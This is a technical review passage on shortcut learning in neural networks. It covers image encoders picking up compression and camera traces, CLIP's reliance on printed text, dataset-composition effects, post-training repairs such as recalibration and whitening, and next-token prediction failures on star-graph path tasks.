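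The planted correlation also made the network more sensitive to resizing and camera make, even though nobody had tied either one to the classes. The network had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general.

Most of the planted correlations are far stronger than the natural one, since even *p* = 0.1 is about twice ImageNet's value. Random recompression also works like an augmentation, because the network trains on every class at many compression settings. The advantage of *p* = 0 over the original ImageNet may therefore not come only from removing the correlation.

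For captions, the team drew three subsets of 6.4 million images from LAION and trained encoders on each with CLIP's loss. The correlation between camera settings and caption topics in the three subsets was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The subset with the strongest correlation consistently gave the most distraction and the worst object recognition, while the one with the weakest tended to give the least distraction and the best recognition. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern.

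These experiments are weak evidence about purely self-supervised training because every encoder in them learned from labels or captions. SimCLR, for example, trains without labels, so a JPEG setting has no label to correlate with. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the trace still helps such methods because two views of one photograph share it. If so, the trace needs to survive the augmentations, but its correlation with the subject matters little. They did not train a self-supervised encoder to check this.

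### Augmentations that blur the trace

Stojnić and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet, adding colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion to a standard set of augmentations. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders in the 2025 comparison, uses the same three augmentations. The table gives percentages, except for distraction, which is in percentage points.

| Measure | Standard augmentations | Three added |
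|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting read by a probe (guessing: 17) | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Resizing read by a probe (guessing: 33) | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Objects recognised | 78.2 | 77.3 |

Distraction fell by about half or more, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 0.9 points. Accuracy on sketches of the same objects rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. The probe still detected the traces well above chance, so the augmentations weakened them without removing them. Blur alone did little to weaken camera traces.

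Ramos and colleagues had run a similar test on image-text training, keeping CLIP's loss and training images and adding only the colour augmentations that DINOv2 uses. Processing traces became much harder to read, and camera traces somewhat harder. The SigLIP encoders don't fit this explanation, because they carry less information about JPEG settings than other image-text encoders although they use no heavy augmentations. They were also trained with a different loss and on different images, and Ramos and colleagues concede that they cannot pinpoint the source of the problem.

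The alignment theorem of Van Assel and colleagues requires augmentations to act on the nuisance, but they can also destroy content. For example, greyscale conversion is a poor choice for an encoder that will later be used to assess the stain on a tissue slide, because it removes the stain's colour.

Saving all training images the same way is not enough either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on artificial images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved at one high-quality setting. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. They suspect that the generator reproduces traces from the photographs it was trained on.

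### What a corpus makes a model tell apart

Cleaning a collection image by image also misses shortcuts that arise from how its parts are combined. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that, for robots that learn by imitation, little variety within each part of a combined dataset and large differences between the parts produce shortcuts.

A short calculation shows why gaps matter. Let *u* be a relevant feature and *v* an irrelevant one, independent of each other within each of two hospitals. If the first hospital supplies a share *w* of the scans, then in the combined data

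$$\operatorname{Cov}(u,v) = w(1-w)(\bar u_1 - \bar u_2)(\bar v_1 - \bar v_2)$$

where the bars denote averages at each hospital. Suppose the hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, 80 and 20 per cent of their patients have pneumonia, and 90 and 10 per cent of their scans carry a certain marker. The marker is useless within either hospital, yet across the combined data its correlation with pneumonia is 0.48. Taking the same proportion of pneumonia patients from each hospital would bring the correlation to zero without touching a single image.

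In a similar test using captions, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on subsets of three million web images that all contained printed text. When no caption repeated the text, accuracy on ImageNet was 19.3 per cent, close to that for a random subset. When every word of the caption also appeared in the image, so that a model could match the two by reading the text, accuracy was 1.2 per cent.

Lin and colleagues also found that an encoder used to filter training data can pass its flaws on to models trained on that data. LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-text pairs with low similarity scores. Lin and colleagues chose subsets by how much the text printed in the images raised that score. Across these subsets, the average score rose from 0.319 to 0.376 while the accuracy of the resulting models fell from 18.1 to 0.9 per cent. A filter that keeps high-scoring pairs can therefore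 favour the worst training data.

The most direct evidence that a dataset's structure can matter more than its size comes from audio. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Abdul Basit Tonmoy studied a model that matches sounds with text. Adding many speech recordings raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3 to 89.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions from 34.8 to 21.1 per cent. Tonmoy then trained the model further, separately on each of two collections, with the same recipe and number of passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

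| Further training | Clips | Emotions | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1 | 89.4 |
| Actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions | 7,442 | 50.8 | 84.5 |
| Varied recordings whose captions name a vocal emotion or sound | 29,428 | 21.0 | 92.9 |

The larger collection did not help the model learn emotion. Its captions read like "a man yelling and ducks in the background", and the model can match that caption to the right recording from the ducks alone. In the actors' recordings, the sentences hardly vary, so the model has to use the tone of voice. The hard negatives of Robinson and colleagues work the same way.

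Tonmoy tested the explanation by keeping the varied recordings and replacing their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only emotional tone. Accuracy on emotions rose from 22.1 to 31.0 per cent, averaged over three runs. Grouping recordings of similar scenes in the same batch had no such effect.

However, the relabelling changed more than the structure of the corpus. Sixteen captions about emotion amount to sixteen class labels, which Tonmoy accepts could be called supervision. A useful control would be sixteen captions about the scene, which would repeat just as often without rewarding attention to the voice. The main emotion test also uses actors speaking matched sentences, like the collection that worked. On improvised speech, the gain from relabelling was only about 2 points. All the results come from one base model.

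### Learned removal of shortcuts

Corpus design and augmentation both depend on somebody noticing the shortcut. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to automate that step in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. At the time, many encoders learned from artificial puzzles called pretext tasks. In one, the network has to identify whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Researchers hoped it would learn what upright animals look like, but it can instead use the orientation of a watermark.

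The method puts a second network, the lens, in front of the encoder. The lens alters each image slightly to make the puzzle harder, while the encoder learns to solve it anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(L(x_i)), y_i\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} + \lambda \sum_i \|x_i - L(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the lens, $F$ the encoder, $y_i$ the answer to the puzzle and $\ell$ the original loss. The weight $\lambda$ limits how much the lens can change the image. The method assumes that the lens can easily find and erase any feature that makes the puzzle easy.

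The lens worked well against a planted shortcut, a small arrow in each CIFAR-10 photograph that showed which way was up. A linear probe on the encoder recognised 17.8 per cent of the objects without the lens and 76.8 per cent with it, compared with 81.8 per cent on photographs without arrows. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the lens raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points across four pretext tasks. With SimCLR, it did not improve ImageNet accuracy but helped on a range of other tasks.

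The lens removes features that make the pretraining task easy, even if they are useful. When the task was the rotation puzzle, it also concealed dogs' eyes and noses. Minderer and colleagues therefore join two representations of each image, one made with the lens and one without. This avoids losing information, but a later classifier can still rely on the watermark. The penalty on pixel changes also keeps the lens from removing some shortcuts that would require large changes, such as a colour shift across the whole image. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) applied the adversarial idea to supervised training, using the altered images to train a more robust classifier.

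### Pairs from different instruments

More recent work replaces artificial alterations with differences that occur naturally. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* that brightening every pixel of a photograph does not reproduce the difference between indoor and outdoor light. Two recordings of the same object by different instruments reflect the real differences between those instruments, even if nobody can describe them.

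*Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100,000 galaxies that two telescope surveys both photographed. A decoder reconstructs the target image, one survey's image of a galaxy, from two representations. A "physics" encoder produces the first from the other survey's image of the same galaxy, and an "instrument" encoder produces the second from up to five neighbouring galaxies in the target survey. Neither encoder receives the target image, so the physics encoder has no access to that image's noise, and recording its own telescope's noise would not improve the reconstruction.

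The team then looked for the most unusual galaxies. The top twelve from AION-1, an astronomy foundation model, included several images with saturated pixels or coloured bands. The physics encoder's top twelve had no such artefacts and included merging galaxies. The physics encoder predicted physical properties about as well as AION-1, and 1,000 pairs were enough for 81 per cent of the improvement from the full set. The method assumes that the two instruments' artefacts are only weakly related, which would be false if, for example, two hospitals printed the same marker on their scans.

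Hospitals also rarely scan a patient twice on different machines. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) uses a generator to produce the missing second image, showing the same patient as another scanner would. On five collections of chest X-rays and mammograms, training on such pairs made encoders more robust to a change of scanner, especially for scanners with few training images. An earlier version, *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), included a control that added the generated images without pairing them, to isolate the effect of the pairing. A generator can vary only the scanner differences it has learned, so an unrecorded artefact may remain in the generated image. In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses real matched scans to improve encoders after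 pretraining.

Training on natural pairs may require changing the loss as well as the data. Content can change between successive video frames, because a car may turn left or right, and standard losses tend to discard whatever can't be predicted from the first frame. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues therefore add a variable that describes the change between the two images, with a penalty that stops it from copying the second image. Mercader-Perez and colleagues prefer generation to contrastive learning for a similar reason, since contrastive learning tends to keep only the detail that both telescopes can resolve.

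### Is the objective or the data the cause?

Evidence on this dispute comes from experiments that change one of the two and hold the other fixed.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Four pretext tasks | Which shortcuts the lens erased |
| Mercader-Perez and colleagues | Galaxy pairs | Contrastive or generative objective | Which properties a predictor could read |
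| Lin and colleagues | CLIP's loss | Captions that repeat printed text | Reliance on text |
| Stojnić and colleagues | Classification loss or CLIP's loss | Correlation of traces with subjects | Distraction by traces |
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP's loss and images | Augmentations | Traces in the representation |
| Minderer and colleagues | Rotation task | ImageNet or video frames | Which features the lens erased |

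Both the pretraining task and the training data affect what the lens changes in an image. On ImageNet photographs, the lens concealed logos, heads and feet for the rotation task, shifted the overall colour for a task that matches altered copies of a photograph, and removed colour fringes left by camera lenses for a task that involves predicting the relative position of two patches. With the rotation task held fixed, the lens reacted most to dogs after training on ImageNet, where dogs are over-represented. After training on YouTube frames, it reacted more to overlaid text and to strong horizontal and vertical edges.

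With the same galaxy pairs, the generative objective did better on six of seven physical properties, and the contrastive objective did better on all five instrument properties. None of these comparisons strictly isolates the objective, since, for example, each pretext task also uses its own image preparation.

The dispute blurs the line between the training method and the data. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method, but they say SimCLR ignores logos because random crops often cut them off. Crops are augmentations, which the other side counts as part of the data. In joint embedding, augmentations belong to both the method and the data, because they determine which differences the loss ignores.

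Some failures also involve no artefact that could be removed. In the growing-digit test of Chen, Luo and Li, the larger digit suppresses the smaller one, but both are equally legitimate, and cleaning the data would not determine which one a user needs.

A few studies vary both the data and the objective. The generated scanner pairs improved robustness under both SimCLR and DINOv2's objective, so that benefit does not depend on one loss. Wang and colleagues' random patches ruined SimCLR's accuracy but not the masked autoencoder's. The drop required both the patches and SimCLR's objective and augmentations, which left the patch in both views, so it makes little sense to attribute it to one factor alone. Differences in network and training schedule may also have contributed.

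A decisive experiment would train one network architecture with several objectives, such as SimCLR, a non-contrastive method and a masked autoencoder, for the same time on the same photographs. It would use each objective on three versions of the data, with JPEG settings unrelated, weakly related or strongly related to the subject. In each case, it would compare giving two views the same JPEG setting with giving each a random one, keeping the crops and colour changes the same throughout. The experimenters would measure distraction and the accuracy of a later classifier once the correlation between JPEG setting and subject has changed.

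The data would be the main cause if all the objectives became equally sensitive as the correlation rose, whereas the objective would be the main cause if they differed widely on the same data and augmentations. If Stojnić and colleagues' explanation for self-supervised encoders is right, a shared setting will matter much more than any correlation with the subject. They trained seven ResNet-50s on altered versions of ImageNet, so an experiment of this size is feasible. Repeating it at CLIP's scale is much harder because retraining is expensive and many of the datasets are private.

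## The case for correcting the model after pretraining

Even developers who could afford to repeat pretraining at CLIP's scale would have to decide which features to discard, and their users would disagree about the choice. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their subjects were better at telling generated images from real ones, a task that depends on fine pixel detail. A newspaper looking for fake photographs may therefore need traces of image processing that a hospital would rather ignore. Some researchers leave pretraining alone for this reason and correct either the released model or the classifier that a user builds on it.

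Such corrections can succeed only if the encoder has kept the content and an artefact merely outweighs it.

### Repairs to the released model

After BiLRP revealed that CLIP relied on printed text, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is the output of one learned filter across the whole image. For the anomaly detectors, which reacted to harmless fine grain, they added a layer that blurs the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP and F1 scores for the detectors, with arrows from the original model's score to the repaired model's.

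| Model | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks (logo added) | 85.0 → 85.2 | 80.5 → 85.0 |
| D2Neighbors (smoother resizing) | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore (smoother resizing) | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.96 |

The repairs recovered all of the lost performance without reducing performance under the original conditions. But the detector scores again cover only five product categories, and blurring would be a poor choice for products whose defects are hairline cracks. Kauffmann and colleagues report the repaired CLIP's accuracy only on trucks, so the repair's effect on other tasks is unknown. It would probably make CLIP less accurate at finding street signs.

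Stojnić and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and added a linear layer after it. They recompressed ImageNet photographs with known JPEG settings and alternated between two steps. In the first, they trained a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. In the second, they trained the layer to make that classifier as uncertain as possible, to push apart the layer's outputs for images that share a setting, and to keep them close to the original representations.

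This reduced sensitivity to compression in every type of encoder tested, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, while accuracy at recognising objects stayed the same or rose slightly. The layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Accuracy on damaged photographs, artistic renditions and sketches often improved, most of all for the encoders that had been most sensitive. DINOv2 had less to gain, and its accuracy on these images sometimes fell.

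### Repairs to the classifier

A hospital that can't alter an encoder can still correct the classifier's output. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tried this on X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so classifiers learn to detect the drain. This is dangerous because a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, and the classifier matters most for patients without one.

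Kina and Petersen start from the observation that ordinary training fits each group of scans to its own prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. Let $\pi_g$ be the prevalence in group $g$ (drain or no drain) and $r$ the classifier's predicted probability. They convert every group to the same reference prevalence $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

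Suppose pneumothorax appears in 75 per cent of scans with a drain and 25 per cent of scans without one. If the reference prevalence is 50 per cent, a scan with a drain and a score of 0.75 drops to 0.50, while a scan without a drain and a score of 0.50 rises to 0.75. The second scan now ranks above the first. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation data, weighted to equalise the prevalences.

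The table shows AUROC before and after this step. The drain points to the right answer for every scan in the first column of results, and to the wrong answer in the second. DenseNet was fine-tuned on the scans, while the other two models are medical foundation models that were kept frozen.

| Model | Drain agrees with diagnosis | Drain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
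| MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

If the scores reflected only the drain, they would be the same for every scan in a group, and recalibration would bring both columns to 0.5. The results are well above that, so the scores must contain other information about the disease, though this could include other artefacts. For the two foundation models, the recalibrated classifiers do better when the drain is misleading than when it matches the diagnosis, which suggests that the correction is too strong. With only 100 test images for each collection, the exact figures are uncertain. Using the method also requires knowing whether each new scan shows a drain. Kina and Petersen had to predict this for most of their training scans with another classifier, whose AUROC was 0.84.

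*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea without access to the model's weights or any labels. In one task, the classifier has to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. A language model rewrites each biography once for each gender, the classifier scores both versions, and the method averages the scores.

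The averaging works because, under their assumptions, the shortcut shifts every prediction by a fixed amount:

$$\log\frac{q_s}{1-q_s} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{attorney})}{P(s \mid \text{paralegal})}$$

Here $q$ is the best prediction from the relevant content alone, and $q_s$ is the model's prediction when the text has the shortcut value $s$. If one gender is 19 times as common among attorneys as among paralegals, and the reverse holds for the other, a biography with $q = 0.8$ gets a prediction of 0.99 with one gender and 0.17 with the other. The average is 0.58. A biography with $q = 0.5$ averages 0.50, so the averages rank the two biographies correctly, although the probabilities are too cautious. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights gives the same AUROC as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. They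 also describe weights based on the probability the model assigns to each version of the text. These weights can correct the predicted probabilities, and the paper includes tests for when to use them.

They fine-tuned six language models on data with such a shortcut and then reversed the association in the test data. The full method raised average AUROC from 0.27 to 0.93 on the biographies, and from 0.06 to 0.73 on a second task, grading mathematics solutions that came with a user's opinion. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave 0.94 and 0.69, so on both tasks the full method did about as well as removing the shortcut from the training data. Without fine-tuning, the models still tended to agree with the user's opinion, and averaging raised AUROC on the grading task only from 0.11 to 0.61.

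The proof assumes that the model has learned the content. If it had not, every biography would get the same average.

A third option is to separate the shortcut from the content inside the representation. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this. Their benchmark helps answer whether a repair has to erase the shortcut, but it does not test repairs to a finished model, because they trained each encoder from scratch with labels for both the disease and the shortcut.

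In one task, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of training scans. In another, the disease was drusen, deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. Each encoder produced one pair of numbers for the disease and another for the shortcut. Rebalancing showed the network the rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often, and the separation method also penalised statistical dependence between the two pairs. The table gives AUROC in per cent on test data where the association was reversed, and how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease pair.

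| Training | Lung fluid | Sex read from disease pair (guessing: 50) | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 85 | 74 |
| Rebalanced | 84 | 67 | 90 |
| Rebalanced and separated | 85 | 54 | 98 |

Rebalancing gave almost all of the improvement for lung fluid while leaving some information about sex in the representation. Separation seems to have helped more with drusen, but accuracy after rebalancing alone varied by about 9 points between training runs.

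### Is the content lost or outweighed?

The truck result suggests that CLIP gave the logo too much weight. Even with a logo on every image, the original CLIP classified most trucks correctly, so the repair only had to stop the logo from overriding information the model already had.

Kauffmann and colleagues do not report a repair for the fish classification task, where the encoders responded to people. But the encoders probably kept some information about the fish, because classifiers trained on the three unsupervised encoders still identified 76 to 84 per cent of the fish in the reweighted images with people. Guessing among 16 species would give about 6 per cent. Some of that accuracy may come from the surroundings, such as a reef or a riverbank. Retraining the classifiers on images where people appear equally often with every species would show how much of the remaining error comes from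 how the classifiers weight the encoders' features, but no one has published such a test.

The added linear layer gives a cleaner argument. If $A$ is the layer's matrix, $z$ the original representation and $w$ the weights of a linear classifier, then

$$w^\top (Az) = (A^\top w)^\top z$$

so a linear classifier could already read from $z$ anything that it can read from $Az$. The layer can change which features dominate, but it can't add any. Stojnić and colleagues applied it to a network they had trained on photographs whose JPEG setting depended entirely on their class. In a plot that places similar representations close together, two classes were almost completely mixed before the repair and better separated afterwards. The network must therefore have kept some information about the objects, even though the shortcut was perfect. This evidence is a picture of only two classes, however, and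 the network had learned from labels.

Most of the evidence that content survives comes from last-layer retraining. Researchers take a network trained on data with a shortcut, discard its final layer, and fit a new linear classifier on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They then report worst-group accuracy. In the tagged-horse example, the groups would be horses with tags, horses without tags, other photographs with tags, and other photographs without tags. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this procedure to identify the features a network has learned, since good accuracy in every group means it had learned the relevant ones. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) went further and tested on images that showed only hair, the relevant feature. A network that had done poorly on minority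 groups reached worst-group accuracies of 82 and 86 per cent after its last layer was retrained.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) made it seem for a time that developers might not need to know the shortcut. It balanced only the classes in the retraining data, without shortcut labels, and reached on average 94 per cent of the performance of full group balancing. To find out why, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the retraining, and kept the total amount of data constant.

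Retraining helped substantially only when the new data was better balanced than the old. Hill and colleagues attributed part of the earlier success to a retraining set that happened to be more balanced, and part to a sampling method that had weakened the original networks. Retraining a classifier on more scans from the same two hospitals is therefore unlikely to help.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain how a probe can neglect a feature that the encoder has recorded. They trace this to the penalty on large weights that led Balestriero and LeCun to prefer encoders with equal variances, and rewrite that penalty as

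$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representations along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how far the score moves for each standard deviation along that direction. If the tag has a variance of 25 and the horse's shape a variance of 1, giving the tag a certain influence on the score costs 25 times less than giving the same influence to shape. The probe therefore favours the tag even when shape would do as well.

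Whitening rescales a finished representation so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. On Waterbirds, where water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Holstege and colleagues used no information about the backgrounds and did not balance the groups. On MultiNLI, a language task where negation words are the shortcut, whitening made no significant difference. The method relies on the shortcut varying more than the content, which may not be true of negation words. If the content varied more, whitening could make a classifier worse.

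These studies used networks fine-tuned with labels for the task. Such training pushes a network to learn the content, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the minority groups. Contrastive training without labels does not create this pressure if the shortcut already identifies every image. The growing-digit test amounted to retraining the last layer on clean data, and the new classifier could still barely recognize the small digit. But in the similar test by Shi and colleagues, self-supervised encoders retained much more information about the photographs than a supervised one did.

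Whether a model retains enough content to make a repair worthwhile depends on the encoder and the feature. The repaired CLIP and the recalibrated medical models suggest that large foundation models often do. Small encoders with a dominant feature can lose almost all of this content, at least when it is measured with a linear classifier.

### Known shortcuts and repeated repairs

The main objection to correcting a model after pretraining is that most methods address only shortcuts that someone has already found. The table lists what each method requires.

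| Repair | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Removing feature maps (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Knowing which filters respond to the shortcut |
| Blurring the input (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Knowing the level of detail at which the shortcut appears |
| Adding a linear layer (Stojnić and colleagues) | Images labelled with the shortcut |
| Recalibrating by group (Kina and Petersen) | The shortcut's value in the validation data and every new scan |
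| Averaging over edited texts (Matton and colleagues) | All of the shortcut's possible values and a reliable editor |
| Separating the representation (Müller and Berens) | The shortcut's value for every training image |
| Retraining the last layer (Hill and colleagues) | Data in which the shortcut misleads more often |
| Whitening (Holstege and colleagues) | No labels, but a shortcut that varies more than the content |

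A less demanding version of last-layer retraining gives more weight to examples that the original classifier got wrong, which are often those where the shortcut misleads. Hill and colleagues attribute its success to indirectly balancing the groups. But it can't work if the shortcut never fails, and in the COVID-19 data every positive training scan came from GitHub. The linear layer trained on JPEG settings also weakened traces it had not been trained on, although these were all low-level pixel patterns. For visible shortcuts, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that suppressing one could strengthen others.

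Balancing is much harder when there are several shortcuts. Two diagnoses and three yes-or-no shortcuts produce 16 groups, so a hospital with 400 labelled scans would have an average of 25 per group, and the rarest groups might be empty.

Kauffmann and colleagues also object that users have to repeat a downstream repair for every new task. Recalibrating a hospital's pneumothorax classifier does not fix its pneumonia classifier, even if both use the same encoder. Repairing the encoder removes the need to repeat the work, but only for users who adopt the new version. For example, a repair to CLIP would not fix PubMedCLIP unless PubMedCLIP's developers repeated their fine-tuning on the repaired CLIP or repaired their own model.

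## Whether the argument carries over to next-token prediction

Most of the evidence comes from images. Language models also learn shortcuts from their data, such as the link between gender and profession that counterfactual test-time augmentation corrects. It is less clear whether next-token prediction itself encourages shortcuts, as contrastive learning does when both views of an image share a watermark.

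The way models are trained gives some reason to suspect that the argument carries over to next-token prediction. When a model learns to predict each token of an answer, it receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the correct earlier tokens can reveal the later ones, so the model learns to copy instead of plan.

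### A path-finding task that rewards copying

Their test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then gives the centre and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the arms are 3→8→5→1 and 3→6→9→2 and the goal is 2, the prompt might list the edges as 9–2, 3–8, 5–1, 6–9, 8–5 and 3–6, and the right answer is 3, 6, 9, 2.

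The only real choice is whether to go to 8 or 6 from the centre. Working backwards from 2 gives 6, because the edge that ends in 2 starts at 9, the edge that ends in 9 starts at 6, and 6 is next to the centre. Under teacher forcing, however, the model already has the 6 when it predicts the 9, so it only needs to find the edge that starts with 6. The same lookup then gives the 2, so copying is enough for every step except the first, which requires planning.

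On new graphs, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest perfectly has a loss of $\log d$ on the first step, where $d$ is the number of arms, and no loss on the others. With two arms and a path of 20 nodes, its average loss is less than 0.04 per node, yet it gets half of the paths wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested it on new graphs of that shape. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large in per cent. Paths have 5 nodes, including the centre, except in the last column, where they have 20.

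| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms | 2 long arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the arm | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary next-token | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 49.2 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 50.4 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The model trained the ordinary way did no better than guessing, and neither did the other two. To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first step. Except on the 20-arm graphs, the models followed the chosen arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

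Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On the five-arm graphs, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre. But the small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. If the model instead writes the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, every step becomes a simple lookup.

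The models also failed when they had to predict only the first step, so copying does not directly interfere with learning it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that copying wastes the rest of the answer, which could have taught the model to trace an arm one edge at a time. Without that help, the model has to find the whole procedure at once. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, there are 10,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one earns no credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search could be much easier if a model tends to repeat the same operation, as this task requires.

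This fault differs from the one that Robinson and colleagues proved for contrastive learning, where an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring a feature. Here, copying and guessing leaves a loss of $\log d$ on new graphs, which a model can remove only by finding the right arm. Next-token prediction can also represent any distribution over answers, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

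$$P(r_1, \ldots, r_n \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $r_i$ is token $i$ of the answer. The objective therefore rewards the right solution, but training doesn't find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to stories, where a writer may have to plan the ending before the beginning. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text generation. In a test on three-digit addition, models learned faster with teacherless training than with ordinary training, but more slowly than when trained on reversed answers.

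### Small changes that make the task learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and then changed the prompt. When the prompt listed each arm's edges in order and put the question before the graph, all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five succeeded. But the models may not have learned to trace an arm because, as Frydenlund later pointed out, this layout lets a model find the first step by looking back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

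A few months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gave a stronger reply. It kept the edges shuffled and generated new graphs throughout training. In one version, the question named a random node on the arm instead of its end. When that node is next to the centre, the model only has to repeat it as the first step, and each node further out adds one edge to trace back, so the model can learn the procedure from the examples in stages. Copying still works for every later step, yet models learned to solve small graphs when given only the goal.

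Several other changes also worked on small graphs, including varying the length of the arms, hiding some of the correct earlier tokens, and training on certain branching trees before testing on stars. Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". On this account, success depends on whether the training examples break the problem into parts.

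These successes were on graphs with at most five arms, and none of the methods kept working as the graphs grew. When the settings were closer to those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, with a fixed training set and the question placed after the graph, naming a random node succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments raises doubts about whether the task measures planning at all. Before answering, the model had to list each arm's first node with its last node. This requires no choice between arms, but only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first and last nodes but could not pair them. The main difficulty therefore seems to be tracing an arm through shuffled edges.

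Frydenlund's most successful changes altered the training examples, but changing the objective can work too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two five-node paths. Next-token training failed again, but training the model to predict several future tokens at once succeeded. Frydenlund also tried a loss that teaches the model to rank the remaining nodes on the path in order, above all other nodes. It worked better than two simpler ways of predicting future nodes.

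Masked diffusion models are a more radical alternative. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, so they can use the goal to work out earlier steps. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), next-token models stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy on five-arm graphs, no better than guessing, while three kinds of diffusion model came close to 100 per cent. Training was unstable, however, and some runs never improved.

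These experiments test whether an objective avoids a specific shortcut, whereas the only evidence for value-based pretraining, which also changes the next-token targets, is better accuracy on benchmarks. The star-graph results don't show that any of the alternatives would make a general language model more reliable, because all these models were trained on the puzzle itself.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's laws

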